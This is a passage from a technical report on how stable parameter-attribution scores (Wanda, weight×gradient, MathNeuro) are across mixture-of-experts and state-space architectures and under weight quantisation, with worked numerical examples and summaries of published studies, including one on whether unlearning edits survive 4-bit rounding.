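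**Mixture-of-experts routing.** Mixture-of-experts models replace an MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. An expert's Wanda scores then depend on how many tokens it receives. An expert that receives 1% of the tokens has input norms about a tenth as large as if it received all of them. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect, but it can give high scores to experts that are hardly used for the behaviour. Calibration sets also have to be larger. With 128 experts and eight chosen per token, the average expert would receive only about 310 of the 5,000 tokens in the worked example.

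A researcher can remove an expert in a mixture-of-experts model by zeroing its output while the router still sends tokens to it, or by blocking it so that the router picks another expert. The gradient measures how strongly the chosen experts' outputs are mixed, but not what would happen if the router chose others. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* left a 26-billion-parameter model out of its stability analysis because the edit was to routed experts, which did not fit a protocol for ranking the neurons of an ordinary layer.

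**State-space layers.** These layers have no attention pattern. They carry a state from token to token and update it at each step:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t$$

Patching changes the state instead of a head's output, and the change persists into later tokens. Freezing $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ makes the layer linear, so its output can be split into contributions. Wanda applies to the ordinary matrices before and after the state, but not to the parameters that control how fast the state fades. Mamba, a widely used design, stores these parameters as logarithms. Setting one to zero gives an ordinary rate of fading and removes nothing, so zero ablation and weight×gradient don't have their usual meaning for these parameters, although backpropagation still gives a valid gradient.

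### Evidence from attribution to inputs

Two recent studies compare attributions across many models, but they attribute predictions to parts of the input rather than to parameters, so their results are only indirect evidence about the methods in this report.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight image classifiers, including a convolutional network and several kinds of transformer. One measure was how often a method's highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. The methods' rankings on this measure had an average correlation of only 0.35 between classifiers. Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by their gradients, scored 0.98 on the convolutional network but 0.55 on a transformer with linear attention, below the 0.61 expected from a random pixel.

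Two methods built for attention, including AttnLRP, were undefined on six of the seven transformers. The gradient-free methods, which hide parts of the image and rerun the model, worked on all eight classifiers without modification, but their scores also varied, from 0.66 to 0.96 for hiding one patch at a time. The classifiers also differed in size, so architecture may not explain all of the variation. The model does not necessarily use every pixel on the object. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of the attribution fell on the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM lost most of its lead.

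Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked whether an open language model can substitute for a closed one. They gave eleven models yes/no questions about short passages, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded the change in the log-odds of the answer. For each pair of models, they calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a linear fit to the other's. The median $r^2$ was 0.72 for the predictions and 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. For the effects of removing single words, it was 0.17.

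Much of the gap between predictions and attributions arises because the models agree on which answers are yes and which are no. Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap nearly disappeared (0.50 against 0.43 for yes, and 0.41 against 0.43 for no). The attributions still agreed far less than the measured ceiling of 0.91 or higher, which was estimated from repeated measurements. If two models respond differently when the same sentence is removed, there is little reason to expect components found in one to have close counterparts in the other.

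Attention patterns agreed much better, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90 between open models. But one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in another's response to removing sentences. Like weight magnitudes, attention patterns can be highly reproducible and still reveal very little about what the output depends on.

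## Stability in quantised models

Many people only run a language model as a quantised copy, which stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Quantisation changes almost every weight slightly, usually with little effect on the model's answers. But a copy that gives the same answers may depend on different weights, so a list of the original's important weights may be wrong for the copy.

### Rounding to a grid

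The simplest kind of quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, give the usual formulas for one row of a weight matrix and $N$ bits:

$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N - 1}, \qquad z = \mathrm{round}\!\left(-\frac{w_{\min}}{\Delta}\right), \qquad q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta} + z\right)$$

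The scale factor $\Delta$ is the distance between grid points, and $z$ is the integer that represents zero. Quantisation replaces any $q$ outside the range from 0 to $2^N - 1$ with the nearest endpoint. The computer stores $q$ for each weight and, when needed, recovers an approximate weight, $\hat w = \Delta(q - z)$, in a step called dequantisation.

If a row's weights run from −0.8 to 0.7, then with 4 bits $\Delta$ is 0.1 and $z$ is 8, so the computer stores a weight of 0.23 as 10 and recovers it as 0.2. With 2 bits, $\Delta$ is 0.5 and the same weight becomes zero, which has the same effect as removing it. In a row of 4,096 normally distributed weights, rounding sets about 1% of them to zero at 8 bits, a fifth at 4 bits and more than three-quarters at 2 bits. Many programs use a separate scale for each small group of weights, which makes the steps finer.

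Other quantisation methods are more complex. NF4, a common 4-bit format, has grid points closer together near zero, where most weights lie. GPTQ rounds one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate, much as SparseGPT does when it removes weights. A weight quantised with GPTQ can therefore end up more than half a grid step from its original value. Some methods also round the activations.

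### Three ways to score a quantised model

A researcher can score the weights of the original model and apply the resulting list to the quantised copy. This requires enough memory to run the original (16 GB for the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model) and assumes that each weight has the same function in both models.

Another option is to dequantise all the weights and save them as an ordinary 16-bit model. Any attribution method will run on it, but it needs 16 GB again. The dequantised model computes the same function as the quantised copy, apart from small arithmetic differences, if the copy rounds only weights. If the copy also rounds activations, the dequantised model omits that rounding and so computes a different function from the network in use.

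Scoring the quantised copy directly takes the least memory, since 4-bit weights need about 4 GB plus a little for the scale factors. To compute a Wanda score, the program records input magnitudes during an ordinary run, as llama.cpp's importance-matrix tool does, and dequantises one matrix at a time. Removing a single weight also works, because the quantisation grid always includes zero. Activation patching works if the activations stay in 16 bits. With 8-bit activations, small effects can round to zero, which is why Wang and colleagues' PAHQ method keeps the attention head being tested in 32 bits.

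### When gradients are available

Rounding is a staircase function. Its slope is zero on each step and undefined at the jumps, so the behaviour metric has no useful derivative with respect to the stored integers. But the dequantised weights are real-valued, and backpropagation can compute the derivative with respect to them. Multiplying this derivative by the dequantised weight $\hat w$ gives the weight×gradient score for the quantised copy.

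QLoRA (Dettmers, Pagnoni, Holtzman and Zettlemoyer, 2023) relies on this to fine-tune 4-bit models. It freezes the quantised weights and trains only small 16-bit LoRA matrices. Whenever a layer runs, forwards or backwards, the program dequantises that layer's weights, uses them and discards the dequantised copy. Passing the gradient through the frozen weights to the layer below requires only $\hat W^\top\delta$, where $\delta$ is the sensitivity of the loss to the layer's outputs, so the frozen weights never need gradients of their own.

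This is enough for attribution patching and for scoring whole neurons. To score single weights, the researcher has to multiply each layer's stored inputs by $\delta$, because the software skips this step for frozen weights. Singh and Sajjad (2025) ran integrated gradients on 8-bit and 4-bit models in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, so gradient attribution on quantised models is practical.

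Software designed only for running models may multiply activations directly by packed 4-bit weights, using fast routines that have no backward pass. The researcher then has to dequantise the model or use a gradient-free method. Finite differences need care in a quantised model because the smallest possible change to a stored weight is a whole step of the quantisation grid.

Rounding activations also blocks the gradient, because each rounding step has zero slope. The usual remedy is to treat the slope as 1 during the backward pass, which gives a usable but approximate gradient.

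### The three-weight example after rounding

Rounding the three-weight example to whole numbers gives $a = 2$, $b = 0$ and $c = 3$. The sum entering the cap falls from 4 to 2, which is still above the cap of 1.5, so the output does not change. But removing $a$ now lowers the output by 1.5, whereas before rounding it made no difference.

| Score | Original: $a$, $b$, $c$ | Rounded: $a$, $b$, $c$ |
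|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| Weight×gradient | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Wanda | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 0, 3 |
| Shapley value | 0.75, 0.75, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75, 0.75, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0 |

A quantised copy can behave like the original but depend on different parameters, so scores from either model can be wrong for the other. Someone who removes parameters one at a time from the original will conclude that $a$ is dispensable, but deleting $a$ from the copy destroys the behaviour. Someone who scores the copy to save memory will find that only $a$ matters, but deleting $a$ from the original has no effect because $b$ is still there.

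### How quantisation changes Wanda scores

Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step. If the weights are normally distributed, the rounding errors are spread evenly within that range, and the input sizes stay the same, the estimated overlap between the top 5% of weights in the original model and in a simple 4-bit copy is about 85%. At 8 bits, it is about 99%. The real overlap could be lower, since rounding in earlier layers also changes the inputs.

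MathNeuro may be more sensitive to quantisation. On each input, it keeps weights whose size falls between two limits, but the weights in a 4-bit row can take only 16 values. If the limits are closer together than two neighbouring values, a row may have no value between them. MathNeuro then can't keep that row's weight on that input, whatever the weight was before quantisation.

**AWQ.** Some methods change the weights before rounding them. AWQ multiplies the weights on input $j$ by a factor $s_j$ and divides the input by the same factor, which leaves the product intact:

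$$(W_{ij}s_j)\cdot\frac{x_j}{s_j} = W_{ij}x_j$$

Activation-aware quantisation multiplies the weights for input $j$ by a factor $s_j$ before rounding and divides the input by the same factor. It uses larger factors for inputs with large activations, where rounding errors change the output most. Suppose a weight of 0.24 multiplies an input of 10 and the grid step is 0.1. Rounding the weight to 0.2 changes its contribution from 2.4 to 2.0. With $s_j = 2$, the weight becomes 0.48 and the input 5. The weight now rounds to 0.5 and contributes 2.5, so the error falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

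AWQ's scaling factor $s_j$ does not change the Wanda score before rounding, because $|W_{ij}s_j|\cdot\lVert X_j/s_j\rVert_2 = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$. This holds only if the weights and input sizes come from the same copy of the model. Combining AWQ's weights with the original's input sizes would multiply the scores by $s_j$. If AWQ divides the input by shrinking a row of the preceding weight matrix, the Wanda scores in that row shrink too, as in the rescaling test.

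**Rotation.** QuaRot and similar methods spread unusually large activations over many inputs by applying a rotation $R$:

$$Wx = (WR^\top)(Rx)$$

With inputs of 10 and 0 and weights of 0.2 and 0.9, the first weight contributes 2 and the second contributes nothing. After a 45-degree rotation, both inputs are 7.07 and the weights are 0.78 and −0.49, so the contributions are 5.5 and −3.5. The total is still 2, but each new input mixes both old ones, and neither new weight corresponds to an old one. Comparing the original and quantised weight matrices entry by entry is meaningless unless the researcher first dequantises the quantised copy and reverses the rotation.

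Whole components are easier to compare between a model and its quantised copy. A rotation generally can't pass through a neuron's nonlinearity, so each neuron in the copy still corresponds to one in the original. Attention heads also still correspond. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) identifies the 30 heads that attend most to the answer in the full-precision model, then steers them in a copy with 4-bit activations. This raised the score on a retrieval test from 0.420 to 0.541 in Qwen3-4B and from 0.431 to 0.593 in Llama-3.2-3B.

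The same steering helped the full-precision models about as much, which suggests that these heads have similar functions in both versions. The choice of heads mattered less in a related comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, where random heads closed 15% of the gap to full precision and the selected heads closed 32%. On the Qwen models, random heads closed none of the gap.

### Evidence from quantised language models

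No published study seems to have compared Wanda or MathNeuro rankings before and after quantisation, although this would take only a few forward passes. The evidence on the stability of forward-only weight scores is therefore indirect, and most of it concerns units larger than individual weights.

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPTQ to make 4-bit and 2-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the copies on facts that the original got right and the 4-bit copy got wrong. At each layer and token, they set the residual stream to zero and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. The 4-bit copy depended on the same layers and token (the last token of the subject) as the original, even though its answers were wrong. In the 2-bit copy, no layer or token stood out.

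Patching the original model's activations for the last subject token into the early layers of the 4-bit copy corrected many of its answers. The same patch did little for the 2-bit copy, whose later layers could not use the correct information.

One measurement comes close to testing a forward-only score. For the original model and its quantised copies, it compares lists of the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest activations at the last subject token. The 4-bit copy's list stayed similar to the original's. The 2-bit copy's list had a Jaccard index of about 0.1 with the original's, meaning the two lists shared about 18% of their neurons. That is well above the 1% expected by chance, but far too low for the original's list to be useful for the 2-bit copy. The comparison covers activations at one token and does not measure the ranking of the thousands of weights within each neuron.

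Singh and Sajjad counted salient neurons in the first, middle and last layers of five models on yes/no reading questions, using the common bitsandbytes library for quantisation. They classed a neuron as salient if its integrated-gradients score was more than 80% of the highest in its layer under any of several ways of combining tokens.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
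| Qwen2.5 3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

The total number of salient neurons changed by less than a fifth in most cases, and Singh and Sajjad conclude that quantisation caused no drastic change. But the totals do not show whether the same neurons were salient. Llama 2 had 1,280 salient neurons before 8-bit quantisation and 1,279 after, and the two groups could overlap almost entirely or not at all. The totals also hide changes within layers, such as the fall from 513 to 142 in Mistral's first layer at 4 bits. Because the cut-off depends on the highest score, a change in a single neuron's score can add many others to the count or remove them from it.

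Their results on redundancy are more relevant to removal effects. They counted pairs of neurons whose activations had a correlation above 0.8. Phi-2 had about 907,000 such pairs at full precision, 749,000 at 8 bits and 782,000 at 4 bits, whereas Llama 2 had slightly more pairs after quantisation than before. If correlated neurons act as backups for each other, a neuron that is dispensable in the original Phi-2 may be needed in the quantised copy, like $a$ in the example. But correlated activations don't prove that one neuron can replace another, and Singh and Sajjad didn't remove any neurons.

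*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored each neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, without gradients, by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer to a factual question. It compared the original model with copies quantised with bitsandbytes, GPTQ and AWQ. The average contribution of the top 300 MLP neurons fell after quantisation, most sharply in the last layers.

This result shows that contributions weakened, but not whether they came from different neurons. The count for each layer is the number of neurons above the original model's cut-off, so one neuron could replace another without changing it. Some weakening was also to be expected, because Wang and colleagues chose four kinds of fact on which accuracy had dropped noticeably.

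The accuracy results show that 4-bit methods can differ too much to be treated as a single condition. Across all the factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.3% at full precision and between 60.1% and 60.7% with the three 4-bit methods. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 73.1% at full precision, 70.6% with AWQ and 70.3% with bitsandbytes, but only 25.2% with 4-bit GPTQ. Attribution scores from the full-precision 14-billion-parameter model would be a poor guide to its GPTQ copy, even if they were useful for the other two.

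There is some evidence that directions in the residual stream stay largely stable under quantisation. *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* tests sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few learned directions. Autoencoders trained on the original Gemma 3 models worked almost as well on quantised copies. In the 4-billion-parameter model, 4-bit quantisation raised the share of variance they failed to reconstruct only from 0.35% to 0.38%.

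Good reconstruction is necessary for the features to carry over, but it doesn't show that the same features are active. A few very large activations can also account for most of the variance, so small features could change a lot without much effect on the reconstruction score.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Attribution to inputs can change greatly even at 8 bits. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, quantised the weights of five image networks trained to distinguish pizza from steak or motorbikes from bicycles. They compared each quantised network's Grad-CAM and LIME explanations with the original's. Grad-CAM uses gradients, while LIME hides random parts of the image and fits a linear model to the changes in the prediction, much as COAR does for components. The table gives the average correlation with the original's explanations.

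| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

The differences between networks are much larger than those between 8 and 4 bits. EfficientNet-B0's explanations changed most, although Rabbi and colleagues describe its accuracy at 8 bits as competitive. LIME's random sampling may explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, because LIME gave nearly identical explanations for DenseNet161.

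These figures concern inputs rather than parameters, but they show that large changes in what a network responds to can go undetected if only accuracy is measured. They also give little support to the idea that gradient-free attribution is inherently more stable under quantisation, since LIME's attributions changed more than Grad-CAM's in four of the five networks.

### Weights that need high precision

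A quantised model can keep a few weights in 16 bits, and researchers have used attribution to choose them. Xiao and colleagues' method, TACQ, scores each weight by

$$|W_{ij}|\cdot\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|\cdot|\hat W_{ij} - W_{ij}|$$

where $\hat W$ comes from a trial quantisation. The last two factors estimate how much rounding the weight would change the loss. This is attribution patching applied to weights, with the quantised model in place of the corrupted prompt. The first two factors are the size of the weight×gradient score. TACQ computes the gradient on each calibration example, averages the scores, keeps roughly the top 0.35% of weights in 16 bits and quantises the rest with GPTQ.

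The estimated damage from rounding is close to zero for any weight near a grid point, however important the weight is. Xiao and colleagues multiply the estimate by $|W_{ij}|$ to correct this, but the product is still close to zero. This hardly matters for quantisation, because rounding barely changes such a weight, but it would be a serious flaw in an attribution method, because the position of the grid has nothing to do with what the weight does. The weights that TACQ identifies as needing precise storage may therefore not be the ones that produce the behaviour.

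When the gradient was used to choose which weights to protect, with GSM8K problems as calibration data and about 2.1 bits per weight, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 36.1% of the test problems, compared with 2.9% after plain 2-bit GPTQ and 73.5% at full precision. SPQR, which protects weights according to their effect on their own layer, reached only 1.2%. The gradient may not explain all of this gap, because SliM-LLM, which also uses a layer-level criterion but varies the precision of whole groups of weights, reached 20.1%. The way a method allocates its extra bits therefore matters too.

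*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2024) reports the most extreme known case, in which setting a single weight to zero could destroy a model's ability to produce coherent text. Perplexity rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell to chance. These "super weights" sit in the output matrix of an early MLP layer and produce an exceptionally large activation that persists through later layers. The researchers found them in one forward pass by looking for extreme values in the matrix's input and output. Keeping them at high precision made quantisation by simple rounding much more accurate.

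A super weight would be a false positive in a search for arithmetic weights, since removing it ruins the model's other abilities as well. An outlier weight can also reduce the precision of other weights in its row during quantisation. If the row from −0.8 to 0.7 contained one weight of 3, the 4-bit grid step would grow from 0.1 to 0.25, and a weight of 0.1 that was previously preserved would round to zero.

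### Edits that rounding can undo

Quantisation can also interfere with changes made after attribution. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied methods that train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average change to a weight was 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest NF4 grid step, which the researchers put at about 0.00084. They argue that quantisation rounds such changes to zero, which restores the forgotten knowledge.

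The results support only a weaker version of this claim. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the hazardous questions, lowered its accuracy on biology questions from 76.3% to 26.0%, close to guessing. Quantising the model to 4 bits raised accuracy to 31.0%, recovering only about a tenth of the loss. If every change to the weights had rounded to zero, the quantised model would have been identical to a quantised copy of the original, and most of the lost accuracy should have returned.

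This is probably because some weights lie close to the boundary between two grid points. A change of 1/47 of a step moves about 2% of weights across a boundary, and each of them shifts a whole step. On average, rounding preserves the size of the change but concentrates it in a few weights. A list of the weights that an edit changed could therefore be badly wrong for the quantised copy, even when the edit still works.

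Sadhu and colleagues propose MANSU, a method for making edits survive quantisation. It uses EAP-IG to choose ten MLP layers, trains only some of the weights in those layers, and then enlarges every change smaller than a grid step to a full step. On the same questions, accuracy was 43.0% before quantisation and 39.0% after it, so rounding strengthened the forgetting. Without the enlargement, accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. It fell by 2.4 points when a random set of weights of the same size replaced the located one, which suggests that the size of the changes contributed more to their survival than their location did. Location still mattered, because accuracy rose by 2.8 points when MANSU used the lowest-ranked layers.

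The same problem affects the interventions in MathNeuro. Under simple rounding, a weight set to zero stays at zero, but strengthening is less robust. Christ and colleagues multiplied the selected weights in their 8-billion-parameter model by 1.01, which changes a weight of 0.05 by only 0.0005. Quantising the model to 4 bits afterwards would erase most changes of that size and move a few weights by a full quantisation step. To strengthen weights in a quantised copy, a researcher would have to apply the multiplier after dequantisation or store the selected weights separately in 16 bits.
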